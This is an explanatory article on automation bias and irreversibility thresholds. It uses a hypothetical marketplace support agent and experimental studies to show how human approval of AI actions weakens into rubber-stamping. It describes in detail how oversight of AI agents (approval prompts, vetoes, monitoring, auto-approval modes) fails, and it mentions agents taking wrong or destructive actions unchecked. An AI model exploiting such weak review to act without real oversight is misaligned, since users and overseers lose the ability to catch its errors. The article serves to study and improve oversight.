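# Automation bias and irreversibility thresholds in automated decision systems

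## Automated decisions, human review and reversibility

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of checking other available evidence. It matters because organisations now use software to help make decisions about benefit claims, loan applications, hiring and medical diagnoses, and they commonly present human review as the safeguard. If reviewers rely on the software's output, their review offers less protection than it appears to. One proposed remedy is an irreversibility threshold, under which software handles decisions that people can undo later and people focus on the rest.

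A hypothetical online marketplace, whose members both buy and sell, uses support software that reads complaints and looks up the related orders. The software can refund a buyer $80, close a member's account for suspected fraud, or permanently delete a member's sales history, messages and invoices. For each action, the marketplace has to choose whether the software proposes it to a support clerk or carries it out directly.

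### Advising and acting

A system that advises gives a person a recommendation, which changes nothing until that person acts on it. A system that acts makes the change itself, such as moving money or changing a record. AI agents are AI systems with tools that let them act, for example by running code, changing records or sending messages. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that this ability to act makes an old worry about over-reliance more serious. A person can still reject a bad recommendation to cancel a booking, but when an agent wrongly cancels the booking itself, no one has had that chance to stop it.

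Many systems act on their own in some cases and only recommend in others. The marketplace might let its software issue small refunds unaided but only recommend closures. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes the degree of autonomy as a setting in the software around the AI model, which an operator can adjust for each task and tool. It therefore makes more sense to ask which tasks the marketplace's software handles autonomously, such as small refunds, than whether the software as a whole is autonomous.

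A system meant only to advise can also end up making decisions in practice, even if no one changes its settings. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, explains in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a process is in effect automated if a clerk accepts a recommendation mainly because the software produced it. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS gives the example of Durham Constabulary, an English police force that in 2017 began using software to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the score. The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as if it acted alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

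*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents and argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the written policy gives it. If a marketplace's clerk approves every account closure in two seconds, the software is closing the accounts, regardless of the written policy or which legal definition of an automated decision applies.

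### Four places for a human

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. A person can approve an action before it happens, veto it during a delay, watch the system and interrupt it, or hear an appeal afterwards. These tasks require quite different amounts of time, information and authority.

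Prior approval means that the software prepares the closure and then waits for a clerk to approve it. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a proposal for dividing security work between people and AI, Ghanem (2026) argues that the time allowed for a decision must be longer than a competent reviewer needs, and that a reviewer without that time should not count as oversight. Shi and DiFranzo want the approval screen to display the exact change, including the final price and the people it affects, because a bare "shall I proceed?" gives the reviewer too little information. For an account closure, the clerk would need to see the evidence of fraud, the member's open orders and any money the marketplace still owes, because a summary written by the software that proposed the closure is a poor substitute.

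The authority to overrule a system is harder to see from outside, because a clerk can have an override button but be afraid to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories of support. Advisers could formally overrule it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so. AI agents complicate review further because, as Mitchell and colleagues stress, the approver is often also the user, who wants the task finished but must judge whether it should go ahead.

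A veto during a delay reverses the default. The software gives notice that it will close the account at six o'clock tomorrow, and does so unless somebody objects. If a clerk ignores the queue, the account closes, whereas under prior approval it would stay open. The notice therefore has to reach someone on duty, and the delay has to give that person enough time to find and read the case, even over a weekend. The clerk also needs the power to cancel without a manager's signature. Notifying the member as well would help, because the member knows the most about the account and has the best reason to look.

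If refunds go out too quickly for either arrangement, a supervisor has to watch the whole stream instead. Ghanem says this supervisor needs awareness across the system rather than depth on each item, and a way to halt it that staff have tested and can use before the harm spreads. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* distinguishes the time a person takes to acknowledge an alarm from the time they take to reach competent control, which can be much longer. If the software issues fifty wrong refunds a minute, and the supervisor answers the alarm at once but needs ten minutes to work out what is wrong, five hundred wrong refunds go out in that time. The supervisor should also learn at handover what the software has done in the meantime.

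Ghanem addresses the problem of speed by moving part of the human decision earlier. Someone accountable decides in advance which actions the machine may take and within what limits, and people audit a sample afterwards. A $100 cap on automatic refunds would be one such limit. It would restrict what can go wrong in those ten minutes, although it would not make the supervisor any faster.

An appeal gives the reviewer the most time and the fullest picture because the consequences are already visible, but it comes too late to prevent them. To appeal, the member has to know that the marketplace made a decision and have a reference that identifies it. The reviewer needs a record of what the software relied on and the policy it applied, plus the power to reopen the account and pay for losses. Shi and DiFranzo add that appeals should be open to people who never dealt with the system, such as a buyer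 whose order vanished when the seller's account closed.

Appeals seem to be the least developed of the four, at least in public documents. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 such documents about AI agents and related systems. Forty clearly described the tools the system uses to act, but only one clearly described how an affected person could contest an action. Companies may have procedures they do not publish, so this is better evidence of what they document than of what they do. Checking a sample of past decisions does not replace an appeal because, as the EDPS points out, the harm may come before the check, and people outside the sample get no review. When someone appeals a deletion, the reviewer may have nothing left to examine.

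### Omission and commission errors

Automation bias leads reviewers to make two kinds of error, which the psychologist Linda Skitka defines in *Automation*, a research report for NASA. Reviewers make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated system did not flag it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong automated output even though other available evidence contradicts it.

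Suppose a thief takes over a member's account, changes the payment card and asks for a refund. The software raises no warning, so the clerk doesn't think about the new card shown on the screen and approves the refund, which is an omission error. A clerk makes a commission error by, for example, accepting the software's recommendation to close a seller's account for fraud, although the courier's log in the same file shows that the parcels went to the wrong town.

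Where the marketplace puts its clerk in the process affects which errors are possible. A clerk who sees every case can make either kind of error. A clerk who sees only the cases the software refers can't catch mistakes in the others, which are settled without review. The decision to refer a case is also an automated output, and it can be wrong. A clerk might stop nine in ten of the wrong actions referred for review, but the marketplace's overall catch rate, the share of all wrong automated actions that a reviewer stops, could still be low if many are never referred.

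### What people can undo

An action is reversible if someone has the authority and means to fully restore the earlier state. An action is compensable if its effects can be offset, for example by a refund, but not fully erased. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo or adequately offset its effects. "Adequately" matters because *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course midway through a task, counts an action as irreversible when compensation is possible but prohibitively costly.

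Closing the account is reversible if the marketplace keeps the data and a clerk can reactivate it. A mistaken refund is compensable because the marketplace can charge the buyer again or ask for the money back, but this takes effort, may fail, and annoys the customer, who is left with two odd entries on a bank statement. Permanent deletion is irreversible once the last backup is gone.

That qualification about the backup shows why reversibility is a matter of degree. In classical AI planning theory, an action is either reversible or not, depending on whether some sequence of further actions restores the starting state. Later research uses a graded score, as does *POLAR* (2026), a system that works out a recovery path before an agent acts. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes, from those with no effect to those that are irreversible. The class next to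 irreversible is for actions that are hard to recover from, meaning that recovery takes a human, an outside process or unbounded effort.

How reversible an action is depends partly on how much time has passed. If the marketplace keeps backups for thirty days, an engineer can restore deleted records only within that period. Reversibility also depends on how much work recovery takes. Extracting one member's records from a copy of the entire database might take an engineer two days, and the marketplace would probably never do that for a member with three old purchases.

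Recovery also depends on who has the means to carry it out. The engineer can reach the backups, but the clerk and the software can't, and the member may not know that they exist. One of Waghmare and Sufi's three conditions for exact restoration is that the party taking the action can already put the earlier state back without anyone else's help. The deletion fails that condition even on the second day, when a willing engineer is nearby. Shi and DiFranzo more usefully ask what can be undone "by whom, and within what time".

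An action can also have effects outside the records. If the software closes a seller's account and sends a fraud warning to the seller's customers, those who read the warning will still know about it after the account is reopened. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, even if someone can later delete the stored message.

### Reversibility and severity

How easily people can undo an action is separate from how much harm it does. Suppose software wrongly closes a seller's account ten days before Christmas, and a clerk reopens it nine days later with every listing intact. The closure was reversible, but the seller has still lost most of the year's best trading days. Permanently deleting an abandoned shopping basket, by contrast, is irreversible but does almost no harm.

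Waghmare and Sufi do not propose replacing severity with reversibility, because even an action that is later compensated can hurt people in the meantime. Ghanem also scores the two separately, among five criteria for how much autonomy to allow, but he calls reversibility the most important because it "converts an error into a cost". That description roughly fits the refund, but it is too generous for the closed shop, where the seller bears the cost of the marketplace's error.

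### The irreversibility threshold

An irreversibility threshold is the level of irreversibility above which a system must ask, wait or refuse rather than act on its own. In the marketplace, the software would issue refunds on its own but would have to ask a named person before deleting anything. A threshold based on irreversibility alone would also let it close accounts without asking, since a clerk can reopen them. The Christmas closure suggests why many designers want the rule to include severity as well. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), for instance, describes an approval gate that sorts each action by whether people can undo it and how much damage it would do if wrong.

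*Magentic-UI* (2025), an agent that browses the web for its user, already uses thresholds of this kind. Developers label each type of action in advance as never, possibly or always irreversible. The agent scrolls a page without asking, because scrolling is never irreversible, but it asks before uploading a file, which always is. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, so a second AI model judges whether the agent should ask the user first.

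Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority advises organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval, "such as high-stakes or irreversible actions", partly because of automation bias. Its framework dates from 22 January 2026 and was the first in the world written specifically for AI agents, according to *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

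Irreversibility thresholds are attractive because human attention is scarce. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from being asked to approve many actions, most of them harmless. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes a dilemma in which too many prompts lead users to click "approve" by reflex, while too few allow the agent to do irreversible damage. A threshold relies on people reviewing requests carefully if the system asks them seldom and about things that matter.

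Reversibility only helps if somebody notices the mistake while it can still be fixed. A seller whose shop is wrongly closed will complain, but nobody reports a refund they didn't deserve, so the marketplace needs both monitoring and appeals to find the errors it no longer tries to prevent. Actions must also be labelled correctly. If someone marks deletion as reversible because backups exist, the software will delete records without human approval, even though they can't be recovered once the backups expire after 30 days.

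Whether the threshold is worth having depends on whether human reviewers stop a useful share of wrong actions, and whether they do so better when they review only irreversible ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the presence of an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists as an open problem how to prevent "meaningless approvals" even when an agent consults its user only about failures and consequential steps. A clerk with only three deletions a week to review might read each one, but might also approve them as readily as three hundred refunds.

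## Why people accept wrong automated outputs

Automated aids can make people miss problems they would have noticed without help. Skitka demonstrated this in the late 1990s with 80 students and a simulated flight task. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and other buttons when a gauge moved into its red zone. A gauge went back to normal after ten seconds, so a student looking elsewhere could miss the event. The eight trials, each a little over eight minutes long, contained 100 such events.

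Half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events and give wrong instructions, but said that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the events and gave wrong instructions on another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Both groups faced the same events on the same screen, so ordinary inattention cannot explain the gap. Commission errors were even more common than these omission errors. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on their screen. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

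Even so, the aid improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. On the 88 events that the aid handled properly, they got about 11 more right than the unaided students did. On the 12 that it got wrong, they got fewer than six right, while the unaided students got nearly all of them. Each failure of the aid lost about four times as many correct responses as each correct prompt gained. At those rates, the aid would have stopped improving overall performance once it failed on about one event in five, assuming that the students grew no warier as it got worse. This calculation also treats every event as equally important. If the missed events had been engine fires and the rest routine radio calls, five more correct responses would not have justified using the aid.

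The students underrated the aid on average, so belief in its infallibility doesn't explain why they accepted its wrong outputs. The aid was 94% reliable, both in announcing events and in giving instructions, and the students' average estimates were about 81% and 82%. Someone who believes that a machine is wrong one time in five still has to work out whether it is wrong in a particular case. The students' opinion of the aid did matter somewhat. In Skitka's table of correlations, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), although she states the opposite at one point in the text.

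### How a wrong output gets past a reviewer

A clerk might approve the software's recommendation to close a seller's account for several reasons, even when the courier's log shows the wrong town. The clerk might not open the log because it is too much trouble or a customer is waiting in another window. The clerk might open it but trust the software more, or not take in the name of the town. Or the clerk might feel that the decision belongs to the software. Researchers have proposed all of these explanations, but they are hard to tell apart from the outside because the clerk clicks "approve" in every case.

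Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the role of effort in *Bias in the Loop* by making it more work to disagree with an AI. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports, though the researchers had prepared the figures themselves. Half the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one. The second group made fewer corrections and let more wrong figures stand, but they also left more of the correct figures alone, so their overall accuracy did not fall.

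Effort thus made people more likely to accept whatever was already there, right or wrong. That might be tolerable for small refunds, but it would be worse for permanent deletions, where a wrong approval does much more harm than a wrong refusal. Laziness does not seem to be the full explanation, though. Beck and colleagues offered half of the workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate tenth, and it made no meaningful difference. But the sum was small, and most workers could not expect to win it.

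A second explanation, set out in a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, attributes most automation bias to how people divide their attention. When several tasks compete, people tend to withdraw attention from the one that a machine appears to be handling. On this account, the clerk could be working hard on other tasks while paying little attention to the closure.

Evidence is mixed on whether people use the freed attention for other tasks. Skitka's students tracked the moving target no better with the aid than without it. In a later simulation, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that people with the most automated of three aids immediately got better at a side task, recording a reading once a minute. Automation bias also appears when people have only one task, so it doesn't require competing work.

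Skitka tested whether people discount evidence that contradicts a computer by showing them both. In three written scenarios, given to 200 students in all, a computer and a set of gauges disagreed. In one, the computer reported that an aircraft's first engine was on fire, while the gauges showed that the second was failing. The students knew how reliable each source was and had to choose which engine to shut down. If they discounted the gauges because the other source was a computer, their choices should have leaned towards it. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the three averages were all close to zero (0.01, −0.01 and 0.04).

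Skitka concluded that the students in the flight task had mostly failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking and dismissing them. The scenarios are a fairly easy test, since a student with two percentages on a sheet of paper has little to do except compare them. When one source in the scenarios recommended action and the other recommended none, students leaned towards the one recommending action, especially if acting seemed safe or doing nothing seemed dangerous. The wrong instructions in the flight task were always to do something, so a preference for action may account for some of those commission errors.

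Manzey and colleagues had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. For 42 of the students, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis whenever a fault occurred. They could check it by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which then showed its reading for ten seconds. The computer logged every click, which recorded what the students looked at. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students accepted it. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

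Seven of those 18 students had skipped some of the necessary checks. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and the readings plainly contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error slowed down when they reached the contradictory readings. Those who accepted the wrong diagnosis spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, as if they had looked at the readings without taking them in.

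They might also have noticed the contradiction and ignored it. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with 88 students, in which they stopped the simulation straight after the wrong diagnosis and asked the students what they had seen. Eleven had accepted the diagnosis, six of them without checking everything. Of the other five, four could not correctly recall what they had just seen. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the real flow was much lower. Only the fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, without giving a clear reason.

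Five people are a small basis for a theory, and someone who forgot a reading may still have taken it in at the time. Still, only 4 of the 77 students who caught the error had similar gaps in their memory. The finding complicates auditing reviewers, because the marketplace could record that its clerk opened the courier's log before approving the closure and still not know whether the clerk had absorbed any of it.

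There is less evidence on shared responsibility. After the flight task, Skitka asked students whether the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). People often put in less effort when they work in a group, and a student may treat the aid as another member of the crew. But these are correlations among 39 students who answered after making their mistakes, so some may have been looking for an excuse rather than describing why they erred. None of these experiments varied responsibility alone, which makes it the least tested of the five explanations.

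### Wrong advice to doctors

The best-known medical test of automation bias in trained professionals, rather than students, is a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

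Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the automated suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. These drops somewhat overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because they are measured against accuracy with right suggestions rather than with none. A radiologist reading alone would presumably have scored somewhere in between.

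*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025, is the most direct recent test with a language model. Its 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions containing clinically significant errors. The model was GPT-4o, which is now old, but its age matters little because the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

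Doctors with the flawed suggestions did significantly worse. Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare innovation, reports that they scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the other group, and that the errors affected three of the six cases. If the whole gap came from those three cases, the doctors lost an average of about 23 points on each, even though some never consulted the model. The trial shows that a course on AI and the freedom to ignore the advice were not enough to protect them. It does not show that doctors would have done better without ChatGPT, because both groups had access to it.

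Showing doctors the evidence behind an automated answer can raise their overall accuracy while also leading them to abandon some correct answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors working in dermatology answer 16 questions each. The doctors then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the doctor had been right and the model was wrong, the doctor switched to the model's answer.

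Almost all of those 17 doctors had looked at the sources and found them convincing. Doctors abandoned the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the sources at random, so harder questions may have produced both misleading sources and less confident doctors. Still, these doctors did check the sources, and were misled by what they found. This differs from automation bias in the strict sense, and telling reviewers to be more careful might not fix it.

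In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate beside each image. Their average error fell from about 14 percentage points to about 12 with the AI's estimates.

For some genetic tests, though, it matters most whether the share of tumour cells is above or below 25%. In 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been on the right side of 25% without AI moved to the wrong side when given a wrong AI estimate. In 29 assessments, an expert moved to the right side when given a correct AI estimate. By this measure, the experts' changes did slightly more harm than good, even though their estimates improved on average. Some of the 38 might have changed anyway, since two estimates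 of the same image often differ. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so it is unclear how many.

The pathologists rarely accepted or rejected the AI's figure outright. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier figure 0.55. This is anchoring, in which seeing a number shifts a person's later judgments toward it. The effect was weaker but still present when the AI's estimate was poor. A clerk deciding how much to refund could be influenced in the same way. If the software proposes $80 and the right amount is $20, the clerk might settle on $50 and believe the review had worked.

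### Rejecting correct advice

People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject correct automated advice in favour of their own or another person's judgment. A human veto does not protect against this mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

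A May 2025 experiment at West Point, the US Army's academy, is the strongest challenge to the idea that people simply do what machines tell them. In it, 236 cadets decided whether aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary by comparing wings and tails with a guide. They had seven or ten seconds per aircraft. After answering, they usually received advice, supposedly from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

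In the easier rounds with AI advice, people rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's recommendation in 3.9% of cases, and the public did so in 9.0%. The advice was correct and the person did not switch to it in 44.4% of cases among cadets and 45.1% among the public. Kahn and colleagues count these cases as algorithm aversion.

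The figures for aversion are probably much too high. The cadets' 3.9% and 44.4% are both shares of 516 cases, which is about the number of easier rounds in which a cadet received any AI advice. That total would include rounds in which the cadet had already given the answer the algorithm then recommended. A cadet who was right from the start had no different answer to switch to, and so seems to count as averse. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

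The evidence for low rates of automation bias is stronger. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and skill, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. They suspect military training explains the gap, but the study design cannot show this because the groups also differed in nationality and answered three years apart. Neither group changed its answers significantly more often on the algorithm's advice than on the human analyst's, so some of what looks like automation bias may be an ordinary willingness to take advice.

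The dermatology study measures aversion more cleanly because it isolates the cases in which doctor and model disagreed. In 171 cases the doctor was wrong and the model was right, and in 61 of these (36%) the doctor did not adopt the model's answer. Doctors gave up a right answer for a wrong one at almost the same rate, 35%. But because the model was usually right, they had many more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, and they passed up 61 correct answers while accepting 17 wrong ones. The West Point conclusion seems correct on this point, although the numbers behind it are doubtful.

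Among the crowdworkers who checked emissions figures, those with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors but also wrongly rejected more correct figures. They were more accurate overall, but four of the seven figures used to score them were wrong. If software were wrong only once in a hundred cases, the same suspicion could easily do more harm than good.

Evidence from ordinary medical practice is also somewhat reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, included a test of whether doctors were copying a language model's assessments. The researchers tried to tell from the clinical notes which doctors had received the chatbot's help, and did little better than chance. This is evidence against wholesale copying. It is weaker evidence about rare errors, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot and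 the doctors usually agreed, and a few wrong assessments could pass unnoticed among many sound ones.

### Why the rates differ so much

The share of wrong outputs that people accept ranges from under 4% to well over half, depending on the study. Much of that variation exists because the researchers counted different things.

| Study | Wrong outputs accepted | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka | 65% | all wrong instructions |
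| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 43% | students with an aid, each of whom received one wrong diagnosis |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 13% | students who accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis |
| Beck and colleagues | 18% to 69%, depending on the type of error | all wrong figures of that type |
| Chanda and colleagues | 35% | cases in which the doctor was right and the model wrong |
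| Rosbach and colleagues | 7% | all assessments with AI, whether its estimate was right or wrong |
| Kahn and colleagues | 3.9% (cadets), 9.0% (public) | all easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |

The error rate in the dermatology study depends heavily on the denominator. Doctors gave way to the model's error in 17 of the 48 cases in which they could have made that mistake, which is 35% of those cases but only 2.3% of all 736 decisions. Both figures are correct, so a vendor or a critic could quote whichever suited them. Neither gives the catch rate, because the 35% leaves out cases in which the doctor already shared the model's error and was unlikely to stop it.

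People are probably also more likely to accept a wrong output if they see it before forming their own opinion. The pathologists, the dermatologists and the cadets all gave their own answer first, so they already had a contrary opinion when they saw the machine's wrong advice. A clerk who opens a case and finds "close account: fraud" at the top has not yet formed an opinion, and is more like the students who supervised the life-support system. Low rates of accepting wrong advice in studies where people answer first may not apply to that kind of review.

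Some errors are also harder to find than others. The crowdworkers corrected 82% of figures with a misspelt number and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% when spotting the error required them to understand the reporting rules. The remaining 69% can't all be attributed to automation bias, because the experiment had no group that worked without suggestions and many of those workers may not have understood the rules. In the life-support simulation, students completed 97.6% of the necessary checks when a diagnosis took two readings to verify, and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system to test it. In those harder cases, the students with the most automated aid skipped the most checks.

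Workload has a less consistent effect. Skitka's students, who accepted the most wrong instructions, were also tracking a target and watching a map. The pathologists had a ten-second countdown for half of their assessments, and made 19 wrong reversals with it and 19 without it. They relied on the AI more under time pressure, and their wrong reversals were further from the truth, off by about 28 percentage points on average compared with 19 without the countdown. With so few cases, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on the number of wrong reversals.

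The rarity of errors is the hardest factor to judge, because experiments must include enough errors to measure how people respond to them. The aid in the flight task failed on 12% of events, and the mammography suggestions were wrong on 30% of the later images. A company would be unlikely to keep refund software that was wrong so often. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. If so, better software could make fewer errors but also make reviewers worse at catching them.

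Whether someone has seen the system fail seems to matter most. In the second life-support experiment, 9 of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail accepted its wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times beforehand made no significant difference. The crowdworkers, however, did no better after starting with three wrong figures than after starting with three right ones. A likely reason is that the students could tell when a diagnosis had been wrong, since the warning light stayed red after a mistaken repair, while the crowdworkers had no such signal. The marketplace's clerk is in a similar position to the crowdworkers, because a seller whose account the clerk wrongly closed may appeal, but the clerk won't learn the result unless somebody passes it on.

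## What happens to human review when approvals are frequent

A careful review can become a formality without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the marketplace asks a clerk to approve 300 refunds a day, of which three are wrong. Reading each file properly takes two minutes, so reading them all would take ten hours, longer than the clerk's shift. Even a clerk with enough time would find nothing wrong in 99 files out of 100. Skimming gives the same result in almost every case, and customers get their money sooner. After a few weeks, the clerk glances at the name and the amount and clicks "approve". By then the prompt does little except delay refunds, which gives the clerk a good reason to want a setting that removes it.

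Many users of AI coding agents, which write software and run commands, have already reached that last step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 105 of 290 problem reports partly to user review. In 80 of those 105, the agent's actions had been approved automatically. Some users turn on this "YOLO mode" to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, including some of the 80, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. Because these are all reports of problems, they don't show how often automatic approval does harm.

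General carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people approve actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely. The figure was still 61% among those who carefully read most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve something without close review (70%, compared with 43% of the rest), even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

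The developers seemed to pay more attention to riskier requests. Only 21% often approved access to passwords and other sensitive files with little scrutiny, compared with 36% for access to the internet or connected tools. But developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to review the agents' requests less closely.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Software that uses past approvals to decide which actions no longer need review would treat an approval given out of fatigue as permission to stop asking.

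### Rare errors and frequent alerts

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who search for rare things, such as weapons in luggage or tumours in mammograms. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

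*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. It distinguished sensitivity, a person's ability to tell a target from its surroundings, from the criterion, the amount of evidence the person needs before reporting a target. Rarity had no significant effect on sensitivity, but it moved the criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there". The true shift may be smaller, since the smallest studies tended to report the largest effects. Professional searchers did not differ significantly from novices. A clerk who knows what a fraudulent refund looks like could therefore still approve one, because fraud is so rare that the clerk needs more evidence before reporting it.

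Attention also drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

A clerk who never learns which approvals were wrong may not do better with feedback on every case. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards "nothing there" was larger in experiments that gave feedback after every trial. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. The marketplace might do better to tell clerks about the errors they missed than to confirm each correct approval.

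Medical alerts are a useful second comparison because approving a refund involves more than spotting a shape in a picture. Prescribing software interrupts doctors with warnings, for example that two drugs interact. Dismissing a warning, like approving a refund, is the easy click that lets work continue. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, estimate that clinicians override 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), which combined 16 studies, put the figure at 90%.

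Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for the cause of alert fatigue in the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners around New York. They studied drug alerts and reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept each one. At that rate, a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would accept 14% if each visit had one more, and about 10% if it had two more. Acceptance also fell as a larger share of the reminders repeated earlier ones about the same patient.

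The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Responses to six new reminders also did not decline over the following months, though they would have if people simply got used to them. The number of alerts and their repetition seem to matter more than a heavy workload or long exposure. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with each other without changing the number of alerts, so other differences between clinicians may explain some of this pattern.

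A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are ignoring good warnings, since many alerts are irrelevant to the patient. Across the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. The best-known figure about AI agents is ambiguous in the same way.

### Two readings of the usage data

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks for approval by default before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these prompts and over time stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic has since offered a mode in which a classifier, an AI model that judges each action, replaces most of the prompts. Cursor, another coding tool, has a similar mode.

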